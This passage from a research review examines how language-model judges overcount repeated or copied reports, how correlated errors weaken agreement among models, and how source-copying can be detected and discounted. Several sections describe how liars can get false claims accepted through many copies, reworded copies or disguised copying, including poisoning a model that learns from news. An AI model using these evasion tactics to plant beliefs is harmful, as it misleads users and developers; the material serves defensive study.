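| Three differently worded reports, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
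| Three identical reports, with a note that they are one wire story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Five identical reports | 55% | 78% | 100% | 86% |
| Ten identical reports | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |

The judges accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, because the reports were their only information about these people. The percentages therefore measure how persuasive the reports were, not how well the judges could detect lies.

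Showing three copies of a report instead of one had a large effect on Llama 3.2 and phi4. Phi4 went from rejecting to accepting 55 claims, and no claims changed the other way. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% of the claims after one report, so it had almost no room to accept more. The increase in acceptance for Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically significant.

The number of outlets affected both smaller judges. Three copies from one outlet had no more effect on Llama 3.2 than a single report, so it was responding to the number of outlet names. Repetition by one outlet had a large effect on phi4, and using different outlets increased that effect.

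When the three reports differed in wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted more claims and Llama 3.2 accepted fewer. Gemini's response is the correct one if identical text suggests copying.

The judges erred most clearly when given the note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. Three reports with this note should be as persuasive as one, but Llama 3.2 accepted 74% of the claims after three, compared with 6% after one, and phi4 accepted 82%, compared with 21%. The note made no significant difference for either judge.

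The limited choice of answers does not explain the effect of copies. When phi4 could also answer Unsure, it answered True for 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three copies.

Copies had less effect when the judges had prior knowledge of the subject. When shown three copies of a false claim that contradicted a well-known fact, phi4 and the two Gemini models accepted it 16% to 31% of the time. But their prior knowledge also led them to reject most genuine updates to known facts, of which they accepted only 11% to 39%.

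### Why ten copies persuaded less than three

Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. This resembles the effect of a suspected campaign.

The possibility that the reports shared an origin probably does not explain the drop. If phi4 had discounted them for that reason, its acceptance should also have fallen when the note stated that they shared one, but with three copies it hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which responded most consistently to information about origins, showed no drop in acceptance at ten copies.

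Prompt length could explain the drop for Llama 3.2. It accepted only 40% of the claims when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports, which made the prompt as long as one with ten copies. Phi4 accepted 93% in the same test, so prompt length doesn't explain its drop. Some of phi4's answers to ten copies exceeded the limit on answer length and counted as rejections, but excluding them raises its acceptance rate only from 50% to 61%.

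Replacing the invented outlets with Reuters, AP and BBC News reduced acceptance of three identical reports from 90% to 55% for phi4 and from 76% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some suspicion would be justified, because rival news organisations rarely publish the same sentence independently, but the experiment cannot show that suspicion caused the fall.

### Caution in Gemini 2.5 Pro

With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims and rejected every true claim about invented people. It discounted the copies too much, because a judge that counted sources would treat three reprints as one report, and Pro accepted 64% of the claims after one report.

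Other notes also had one-sided effects. When a note described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, acceptance fell from 100% to 36%, again lower than for a single report. A false note that three identical reports were independent did not significantly change acceptance. Metales and colleagues conclude that Pro treats a note about shared origin as a warning.

Even without a warning instruction, a plain table listing the same wire-story number beside each outlet reduced acceptance to 1% for Pro, 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% for Llama 3.2, though phi4 still accepted 88%.

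Forcing Pro to choose between True and False exaggerates its reaction. When it could also answer Unsure, it answered True for only 11% of the claims after one report and Unsure for the rest. After the labelled copies, it answered Unsure every time, so the gap in True answers shrank from 64 percentage points to 11. Much of the apparent rejection was doubt that Pro could express only by answering False.

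This caution is useful for keeping out lies, but it is less suited to ordinary news. Agency stories were the most common kind of copy in the sample that Metales and colleagues classified, so a judge that rejects a claim whenever the reports are shown to come from one agency would reject many true stories.

### Recognising a shared origin and using it

A model may count copies twice because it doesn't recognise their shared origin, or because it recognises the origin but doesn't use it when answering. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested these two explanations separately with 13 models and 500 invented scenarios.

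In one scenario, a trusted record gives a binder's location at 10:00. Messengers later relay other people's observations, and the model has to choose which of two cabinets the evidence better supports as the binder's location at 14:00. Separate prompts tested whether the model understood the scenario, for example by asking which message came from which observation. Each scenario produced 48 prompts, none of which included the model's earlier answers.

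Zhang and colleagues measured how much a model used a piece of information by changing only that information in a scenario. In one test, two observers disagreed. One had been right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight, and the researchers swapped these track records. In another, they changed whether two messages came from separate observations or from the same one. The table shows by how many percentage points the models' choices changed in the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

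| Model | Origins identified correctly | Effect of swapping track records | Effect of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 99% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

All five models could nearly always tell where the messages came from, and they could name the observer with the better record at least 98% of the time. But the effect of this information on their choices ranged from none to a complete reversal, so testing whether a model recognizes it is a poor way to predict how the model will weigh evidence.

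Zhang and colleagues did not define a correct answer for these choices because the evidence left the matter unresolved, so a larger effect is not always better. Their independence test included observers who had been right in seven of eight earlier cases and others right in four of eight, which the researchers treat as chance level. A second independent report from an observer at chance level adds no evidence. On a two-way question, a report from an observer who is right seven times in eight has a likelihood ratio of 7, and one such report may already decide the choice. Even a perfect reasoner might therefore change few answers when the reports become independent.

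GPT-6 Sol's results are close to this pattern. In the independence test, whether the observers had good or chance-level records changed its choices by 94.3 points, so other factors could have little effect. GPT-5.4's results are harder to defend, because independence affected its choices almost as much when the observers were at chance level as when they were good. For Claude Opus 4.7, independence had a larger effect with chance-level observers than with good ones.

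A further test separated repetition, the number of speakers and the number of origins. It started with one message and made three changes in turn:

1. The same messenger repeats the message.
2. A second messenger passes on the same observation, replacing the repetition.
3. The second messenger passes on a separate observation instead.

| Model | Repetition | Another speaker | Separate origin |
|---|---|---|---|
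| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |

Although the choices themselves have no correct value, the effects of repetition and extra speakers (the first two columns) should be zero, because the messengers only pass on what others observed. GPT-5.4 came close. For Claude Opus 4.7, the two effects add up to 27.0 points, the same as the effect of a separate origin.

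Repetition made GPT-6 Sol less likely to choose the reported location, which is also an error because repeating a message does not weaken the original observation. But its response to a message from a separate origin shows that it can use independence, despite the 0.7 points in the earlier test. A single score for how much a model values independence would hide this difference.

### Bringing known facts into the answer

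Models that fail to use information sometimes succeed when the prompt draws attention to it. Zhang and colleagues tried this with three Qwen models. Restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the effect of swapping track records from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B. Arranging the same facts as a structured list made no further difference. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence, including a warning not to count reports with one origin as independent, raised the effect to 64.4 points.

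Adding text of the same length without the relevant facts did not increase the effect, so the facts themselves mattered. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B changed by less than one point under every version, but it responded more strongly to separate origins when the rule was present. The same instruction can therefore affect different kinds of judgement in different models.

Models can similarly recognise where real medical papers come from without using that information. A clinical trial often leads to several papers, such as one with the main results and a later one analysing some of the patients. The later paper can add useful detail, but both report the same trial.

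In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a claim about a treatment and an initial report from a trial. They then asked which of two further papers came from an independent trial and not from the original one. GPT-5.5 answered correctly in all ten attempts for each of three treatments, for migraine, asthma and kidney disease. But when separate prompts asked it to weigh the later paper from the original trial as evidence for the claim, it marked that paper as independent corroboration in all five attempts for each treatment.

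These 15 errors come from only three cases, because every attempt for a given treatment used the same prompt. They show that the mistake recurs when the prompt is repeated, but not how common it is across medicine. The prompts that asked for a judgement also did not mention the earlier question about the trials. In two later cases, an instruction to group papers by trial prevented the error.

### What counts as an error when provenance is hidden

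In the experiments with named users, notes or trial papers, a model could see that the reports shared an origin. It is harder to say what a model should do when the prompt leaves out where the reports came from. Bara's proof implies that the correct answer then depends on how common copying is.

Suppose a judge expects an unknown outlet to be right about a person's birthplace 40% of the time. There are 100 equally likely cities, and mistakes are spread evenly among the wrong ones. After one report, the claim is 40% likely to be true, so a judge that must answer True or False should answer False. The table shows the probability after three outlets name the same city, both when the reports are all independent and when they are all copies of one report.

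| Chance that the reports are copies | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.97% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 100% | 40% |

The correct answer becomes True only if the chance of copying is below about 24%. So a judge that accepts the claim after three reports but not after one could be right or wrong, depending on where the reports came from.

If the outlet is right 70% of the time, the correct answer is True after one report and stays True however many copies follow. Gemini 2.5 Flash's high acceptance rate would therefore be reasonable if the model gives news outlets a better than even chance of being right about birthplaces. Acceptance rates also don't measure confidence, since a model that accepts 71% of a set of claims has not necessarily given each one a probability of 71%.

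The judges could tell little about copying from the text itself, because they saw only single sentences, and two reporters could easily write the same short sentence about a birthplace. The increase from one to three unlabelled reports is therefore less clearly an error than Llama 3.2 and phi4's failure to respond to the note.

The same applies to Naphade's experiment, which left out web addresses and publication dates by design. The only evidence the models had of a shared origin was the facts and arguments that the paraphrases had in common.

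Retrieval systems usually know a page's address and often its publisher and date. Leaving these out of the prompt makes some double counting unavoidable, even for a model that would have used them. Including them creates a different risk, because source labels can be false. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight evidence receives even when nothing in the prompt confirms that source. A model could therefore give a false document more weight if it is labelled as coming from a government registry, since Schuster and colleagues found a preference for official sources.

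## Agreement among texts written by language models

A page's address and publisher do not show whether a person or a language model wrote it. This matters when counting reports as evidence, because models can write any number of reports about a bridge without anyone looking at the bridge or its records. Their reports can also share mistakes, even when the models come from different companies.

Language models can make the same mistake because developers train them on much of the same web text, so a wrong date that is common online can end up in many models. Models can also inherit mistakes from a shared base model, since companies often build new products by training an existing model further. Users may not know about such connections. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both got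 a question wrong in one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

Models that search may also retrieve the same pages. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that majority votes among five runs that had read the same posts still accepted unsupported claims more than half the time.

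### How often wrong models agree

Kim and colleagues used the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the wrong answers matched on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice among wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

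Independent models could also match more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If about three-quarters of mistaken models chose the same wrong option on each question, two independent models that were both wrong would match 60% of the time. The table therefore doesn't prove that shared training causes the matches, but agreement is weaker evidence of truth whether the cause is shared training or tempting wrong answers.

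Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This may be because models are becoming more alike as they improve, or because the questions that good models still miss mostly have a tempting wrong answer or a faulty answer key.

A small test of newer models gave similar results. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and gave the same answer on 10 of them (71%), compared with 38% expected from how often each model chose each letter. Observed and expected agreement were 67% and 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 50% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.7, though the difference for Opus was not statistically significant.

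Models sometimes agree on a wrong answer for an identifiable reason. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement between models can be a better check on reasoning than a model trained to grade each step. But of six problems on which four models agreed on a wrong answer, it judges four to be genuine failures. In one, every model followed the same convention and gave an energy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram, so their agreement could not reveal the mismatch.

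### What a second model adds

Models can also be wrong on the same questions more often than chance predicts. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Then

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

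The rate at which two models accept the same false claim is the rate expected from independent errors plus the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. Both would accept 4% of them if their errors were independent, but 9.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce this to 8.2%. If each model accepted only 15% of false claims, both would accept 6.8%, even with the correlation still at 0.36.

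In a test of 15 open-weight models, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Yet the rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and in another version of the test it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Both versions used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer.

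This example combines both kinds of dependence. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. The table shows how likely an answer is to be right when both models give it.

| Dependence between the models | Probability that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|
| None, with wrong answers spread evenly | 94% |
| Same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong | 90% |
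| The same, plus an error correlation of 0.26 | 86% |
| The same, plus an error correlation of 0.36 | 85% |

The 60% and the correlations come from different tasks, so this is only an illustration. The second model is still useful, but it adds 15 or 16 percentage points instead of 24.

### Larger panels

Developers sometimes have a panel of models vote on whether an answer is acceptable. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The task was to determine whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models statistically equivalent to 2.18 independent judges.

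All nine models were wrong on 51 sentence pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The models all gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with 99.99% expected from independent judges. The majority answer was right on 72.0% of all pairs, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. The label counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

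Even the average correlation between models can understate how often a large panel fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while calculations based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%. Correlations between pairs do not determine how often the whole group fails, because every model may fail on the same few problems. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. The models may also have given different wrong answers, in which case a reader might still have noticed disagreement.

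### Why agreement cannot check itself

Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove that if models judge an item only through a shared representation, such as a common impression that a bridge looks like a 1930s design, their agreement cannot show whether that impression is correct. Once the impression is fixed, the models' answers do not depend on the truth, so the same pattern of answers would appear whether the impression was right or wrong. Adding models reveals the impression more precisely, but testing it requires an outside check. Real models differ in some ways, so the proof applies to the part of their judgement that they share.

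Logic can sometimes show that two models share an error, even when nobody knows which claim is false. Gorbett and colleagues showed models pairs of claims of which exactly one had to be true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one. For written answers, this check detected 30% to 78% of the cases in which both models accepted a false claim, depending on the dataset. It cannot detect cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

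### Asking one model many times

Repeated answers from one model have the most in common, since the same weights produce all of them. Each answer is a random draw from the probabilities the model gives to possible answers. If a model answers 1932 fifty times out of fifty, it almost certainly gives that answer a high probability, since a probability below 94% would produce such a run less than 5% of the time.

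Getting the same answer from a model many times shows that the answer is stable, but not that it is true. A model that learned the wrong date from its training text could repeat it just as reliably. Repetition does help with random errors. If a model usually calculates correctly but sometimes drops a digit, its most common answer is more likely to be right than a single answer.

Ding measured how well the stability of a model's answers predicts their accuracy, using 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from models in the GPT-4.1 family. The participants asked each question 50 times, using four-option science questions and mathematics competition problems. Across models and question types, the rank correlation between how often the answers agreed and whether the majority answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means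 a perfect one.

At least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed on 77% of the science results, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about equally accurate. In Ding's smaller test of Claude models, answers this consistent were wrong 20% of the time for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7. A few questions may have faulty answer keys, and GPT-4.1 is well behind current models, so these error rates are weak evidence about the best models now.

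The answers were also less stable than they appeared from the repetitions. When Ding reordered the options on 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same across all orders for only 56% of them. Part of the agreement came from the position of an option rather than its content.

Stopping once the answers agree can still save computing. Ding calculated that doing so would have cut the average number of samples from 50 to about 20 without increasing the error rate.

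### Many reports from one document

Bara tested what happens when a system treats repeated readings of a document as independent evidence. The experiments used more than 20,000 calls to a small language model, which read short memos about the revenue of invented companies. Each memo gave one figure directly and two that the model had to calculate, and the model estimated the total. Each memo differed from the true revenue by a random error, so every reading of the same memo included the same error.

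The system pooled the estimates into a 95% interval for each company's revenue. Coverage is the share of companies whose true revenue falls inside the interval, so it should be about 0.95. The table shows the coverage when the system treated all reports as independent.

| Reports | Underlying documents | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.940 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.400 |
| 32 | 1 | 0.263 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.927 |

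More reports made the intervals much narrower but hardly improved the estimates. With 32 reports from one memo, the typical error was 5.5 times as large as the system had calculated. With 16 reports from 16 memos, the assumption of independence was correct, and the system no longer underestimated its error.

Telling the system which reports shared a memo kept coverage between 0.850 and 0.940. Coverage was still slightly below target because separate runs tended to misread a memo in the same way, with a correlation of 0.719 between their reading errors. Including the memo's own error raises the correlation between two reports' total errors to about 0.81, so 32 reports gave only as much information as about 1.2 independent ones. If the reading errors had been unrelated, the 32 reports would have given as much information as about 2.8 independent ones.

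Correcting for the shared reading errors brought coverage to between 0.940 and 0.953. Bara decided to test this correction after the simpler one had failed, but estimated the correlation on separate data. The experiments covered only one small model and one kind of artificial memo. A better model would make fewer reading errors, but most of the remaining error would then come from the memo itself, and extra readings would help even less.

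### A filter that reacted to wording

Bara also tested whether a similarity filter could recover the number of documents. The filter grouped the explanations given with the estimates when their meanings were similar, and counted each group as one source. For each of 200 companies, it received four reports that came from either one memo or four.

A program then replaced the explanations with standard text in either similar or different styles, leaving the estimates unchanged. Switching from similar to different styles raised the filter's average count by 1.425 sources, while switching from one memo to four raised it by 0.040, which was indistinguishable from zero.

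Changing how similar two explanations had to be for the filter to combine them did not solve the problem. At every setting, the filter either combined at least 84.6% of the pairs from different memos or separated at least 84.6% of the pairs from the same memo.

This test was deliberately hard, because the replacement text contained no clues to which memo a report came from. Real reports often contain such clues, for instance when they share an unusual mistake. The result shows that such a filter can fail badly, but not how often it would fail on ordinary pages.

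### How much web text is machine-written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages, dating from 2019 to 2026, from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They included enough pages from the most heavily linked sites, then weighted the results to represent all eligible pages in the archive.

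Programs that detect AI text wrongly flag some human writing and miss some machine writing. Visokay and colleagues used two detectors and corrected for both kinds of error. They used pages from before 2022, when machine-written text was rare, to help estimate how often the detectors raised false alarms, and texts of known authorship to estimate how much machine writing the detectors missed.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
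|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| On the most central sites | 11.6% |
| On the least central sites | 27.5% |

The 95% interval for the overall estimate is narrow, from 22.9% to 24.4%, but it doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. The archive is incomplete, and the estimate leaves out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. It also groups pages that a model edited with pages that a model wrote entirely.

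In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on 10% of English pages in July 2026, compared with 32.8% in the first study. They used the same archive and one of the same detectors, but did not correct for the detector's errors. Missed pages alone would explain the gap only if the detector missed about 70% of machine-written pages, so the two studies probably also differ in which pages they sampled or how much editing they counted.

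Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the lower estimate rises to more than a third. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to the Pew Research Center, which carried out the study, and those pages may not be typical.

### The origins behind a search result

A machine-written page can be true, and it can have an independent origin. If a historian asks a model to tidy up notes from an archive, the page still reports what the historian found there. But if a website owner asks a model for a history of a bridge without supplying any material, the page can report only what the model learned in training or retrieved. The share of machine-written text therefore does not directly show how many pages lack an independent origin.

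If ten pages were chosen at random from the least central sites, there would be an 81% chance that at least two contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, compared with 33% for the most central sites. Search results are not random samples, but a search on an obscure topic may find little outside small sites. Machine-written pages are therefore probably most common on topics with the fewest other pages to check them against.

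Suppose a search for the bridge returns four pages by people who used the archive and six that language models wrote from those four. All ten may use different words, but they have at most four origins. If the six pages enter a new model's training text, 1932 will also appear more often there, although nobody has checked the date again.

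## Counting origins instead of reports

Counting origins instead of reports would prevent double counting, but writers rarely say what they copied. A reader or a program therefore has to work out which reports depend on which, and can do this by comparing their wording, names, figures, or mistakes. These comparisons will sometimes be wrong, because two independent reports can look exactly like a report and its copy, but even an imperfect comparison might keep a model from counting most copies.

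### Comparing the wording

Near-duplicate detection looks for pairs of articles with a lot of text in common. The program that Metales and colleagues used to measure copying in the news links two articles if they share at least about 60% of their overlapping five-word sequences. Each group of linked articles then counts as one origin.

Checking every pair among 200,000 articles would take about 20 billion comparisons, so the program computes a short numerical summary of each article and compares only articles whose summaries partly match.

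To find out what the program misses, the researchers made two kinds of copies of 200 articles. The first imitated a local editor's reprint, with the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text removed. The program linked 92% of these to their originals. For the second, the researchers asked a language model to retell the story in its own words while keeping every fact, name and number. The program linked none of these retellings to their originals, whichever of three models wrote them. Changing one word can break five sequences, so replacing every fifth word is enough to leave two texts with no sequence in common.

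Grouping can also be wrong when two articles share little text but both resemble a third, because all three end up in one group. In the news sample, only 5% of the groups with three or more articles contained a pair below the similarity threshold.

### Comparing names and figures

A rewrite changes the words of a story but usually keeps its people, places, dates and sums of money. A reporter who covers the same event independently tends to add new ones, such as another witness. Metales and colleagues therefore list the names, figures and quotations in an earlier and a later article and calculate

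novelty = items found only in the later article / all items in the later article

If the later article contains ten items and eight of them are also in the earlier one, its novelty is 0.2. The program treats an article with a novelty below 0.4 as a copy.

| Later article | Median novelty | Treated as a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Machine rewrite | 0.21 | 91% |
| Machine rewrite with invented details | 0.31 | 74% |
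| Independent report of the same event | 0.68 | 1% |
| Ordinary article from the same source | 0.57 | 17% |

The rewrites in the table came from phi4. For all three rewriting models, the test distinguished rewrites from independent reports with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. This means that a randomly chosen rewrite had lower novelty than a randomly chosen independent report 98% to 99% of the time. A standard measure that compares the distinctive words in two texts did about equally well.

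The last row shows the main weakness. The test caught only 11 of 63 articles based on an agency story or a press release, because journalists usually add some names and figures. Shared word sequences were a better clue for these articles, because some of the journalists had kept long passages. But if ten newsrooms adapt the same agency story, both tests could still miss the shared source and the story could count as several origins.

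The test also ignores what an article says about the names in it. If two articles have the same names and figures, but one reports that a minister confirmed a story and the other that the minister denied it, the program would treat the second as a copy of the first.

### Comparing mistakes

False reports can spread widely before anyone corrects them. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) gives the examples of a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a supposed second bankruptcy of United Airlines. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) shows how such mistakes can reveal which sources copy from which.

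Their method works from a table of the values that different sources give for the same facts, so it doesn't need the sources' text. In their example, five sources list where five computer scientists work, and only the first source is right about everyone.

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
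| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, and source 5 made a copying mistake. A majority vote therefore gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong.

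Sources 1 and 2 also agree on three of the five researchers, but only on true values. Suppose, as Dong and colleagues later did for real data, that an independent source is wrong 20% of the time, that there are 100 equally likely wrong answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its values. Bayes' rule then gives the following effects for each fact.

| What two sources do | Probability if they are independent | Probability if one copies the other | Effect on the odds of copying |
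|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same true value | 0.64 | 0.77 | multiplied by 1.2 |
| Give the same false value | 0.0004 | 0.16 | multiplied by 400 |
| Give different values | 0.36 | 0.07 | divided by 5 |

Two good sources will often both give the true value, so a shared true value is weak evidence that one copied the other. A shared false value is stronger evidence, because two independent sources would both have to be wrong, which happens 4% of the time, and the second would also have to pick the same one of 100 wrong answers as the first. If one source copies the other, they share a false value whenever the copied source is wrong.

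Suppose that two websites give the same opening dates for ten bridges, and that the probability of copying was 20% beforehand. That probability rises to 61% if all ten dates are right, and to 99.8% if one of them is wrong.

This creates a circular problem. The program needs to know which values are false to detect copying, but it needs to know who copied to work out which values are false. Dong and colleagues solve it by repetition:

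1. Estimate the probability of copying for each pair of sources, allowing for the possibility that any shared value is true or false.
2. Count the votes for each value, reducing each vote by the chance that the source copied it, and choose the value with the highest total.
3. Estimate the probabilities of copying again, now treating the chosen values as true, and repeat until the choices stop changing.

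To illustrate the second step, suppose three sources give the same value, each pair has a 40% chance of being dependent, and copiers copy 80% of their values. The first source counts as one vote. The second counts as 1 − 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.68, and the third as 0.68², or 0.46. The value gets 2.14 votes instead of three.

In the example with five sources, the program at first gave sources 1 and 2 an 87% chance of being dependent. After it chose the likely true values, that probability fell to 18%, while the probabilities for sources 3, 4 and 5 stayed at 97% or more. The program then got four of the five researchers right. A second version, which also estimates how accurate each source is, got all five.

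Dong and colleagues also tested the method on author lists for 1,263 computer-science books from 877 online bookshops. They checked the results for 100 of the books against the covers. Voting gave the right authors for 71% of these, discounting copied votes raised this to 83%, and also estimating each shop's accuracy raised it to 87%. A vote among only the ten shops that others seemed to copy most was right for 58%, so being copied often was a poor sign of accuracy.

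The method doesn't work if a source gives only one date. It can also mistake an error that sources often make independently for copying. If two independent sources that are both wrong give the same wrong answer half the time, a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by only about 8. A program that still multiplied them by 400 would report copying far too often. Dong and colleagues describe an adjustment for false values that are more common than others.

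Liars can also disguise their copying. In a simulation with 25 other sources, a thousand sites that copied everything from one liar could not get a single false value accepted. But six liars were enough when the copiers took only half of their other values from the first liar and picked the rest at random. Four were enough when the first liar was right about everything else and the copiers took 80% of their other values from it. With this second method, it took more than 700 liars to get five false values accepted.

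### Discounting within groups

Once a program has grouped the reports, it can keep one report from each group and ignore the rest. This wastes evidence if the others add something of their own. Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, proposes giving each group partial credit instead. The input is a set of reports with their likelihood ratios, grouped by shared origin, such as the same author or the same underlying document. The program takes the logarithm of each ratio, so that evidence adds instead of multiplying, and sums the logarithms within each group. It then multiplies each group's sum by

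1 / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

where m is the number of reports in the group and ρ is how strongly they are correlated once it is fixed whether the claim is true. Adding the results to the logarithm of the starting odds gives the final odds. This is the formula for the effective number of sources, applied to one group at a time so that independent sources keep their full weight.

Suppose that five pages date a bridge to 1932, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. Four of them draw on one agency story, with a correlation of 0.8, and the fifth is independent. The group of four counts as 1.18 independent pages, so all five count as 2.18. If the probability of the 1932 date was 20% before reading the pages, it rises to 73%. Treating all five pages as independent would give 98%, and counting each origin once would give 69%.

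The discount is only approximate for yes-or-no reports. Shao and colleagues calculated that when three reports from one source split two to one, together they are worth exactly one report for the majority answer. Wu's formula values them at only 0.63 of a report at a correlation of 0.3, because it discounts disagreement as well as agreement. Wu suggests choosing the correlation that best predicts known outcomes, but has not yet done this or tested the rule for forming groups.

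Wu also points out that counting only the sources that make a claim overlooks those that considered it and didn't make it. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and each independent source would assert it 90% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. If two of three sources assert the claim, the probability that it is true is 39%. If two of six do, it is 0.1%. This calculation applies only if every source addressed the question. A page that a search failed to return is not evidence against the claim.

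### A simulated news stream

Metales and colleagues simulated 30 days of reports to test whether grouping reports protects a model that keeps learning from the news. The reports contained 500 true claims and 171 lies. Half of the true claims had one independent origin, and the others had two or three. Each lie reached the model as an original with ten copies, as an original with ten reworded copies, or from two sources that had agreed on the lie without copying each other.

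The researchers tried several rules for deciding which claims the model should learn. Some rules only counted reports or groups, while others used an LLM judge. In the simulation, the researchers used the word-sequence program and assumed it would link 92% of ordinary copies to their group and no reworded ones. The table gives the share of claims each rule accepted.

| Rule | True claims | Copied lies | Reworded lies | Colluding lies |
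|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept after three reports | 25% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Accept after reports from two groups | 50% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| phi4 judges all the reports | 51% | 57% | 67% | 60% |
| phi4 judges one report per group | 50% | 33% | 67% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash judges all the reports | 85% | 75% | 80% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash judges one report per group | 84% | 65% | 80% | 69% |

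Requiring three reports accepted every copied lie but only a quarter of the true claims, because most true claims had fewer than three reports. It rejected the lies told by colluding sources only because the simulation gave each of those lies two sources, and it would have accepted them with a third.

Requiring two groups worked little better, since a single missed copy looks like a second origin. If the program links each copy 92% of the time, it links all ten copies only 43% of the time, which leaves 57% of copied lies with at least two apparent origins. With thirty copies, that share would rise to 92%, so a liar could gain from sending more copies.

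When judges saw only one report per group, the share of copied lies they accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points for all four judges. The share of true claims they accepted fell by at most 4.2 points. The improvement was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which usually accepts a claim from a single report and so depends little on copies. After training, the model that relied on Flash had learned 87% of the copied lies about invented people when Flash saw one report per group, compared with 88% when it saw every report. With phi4 as the judge, the figure fell from 83% with every report to 51% with one per group.

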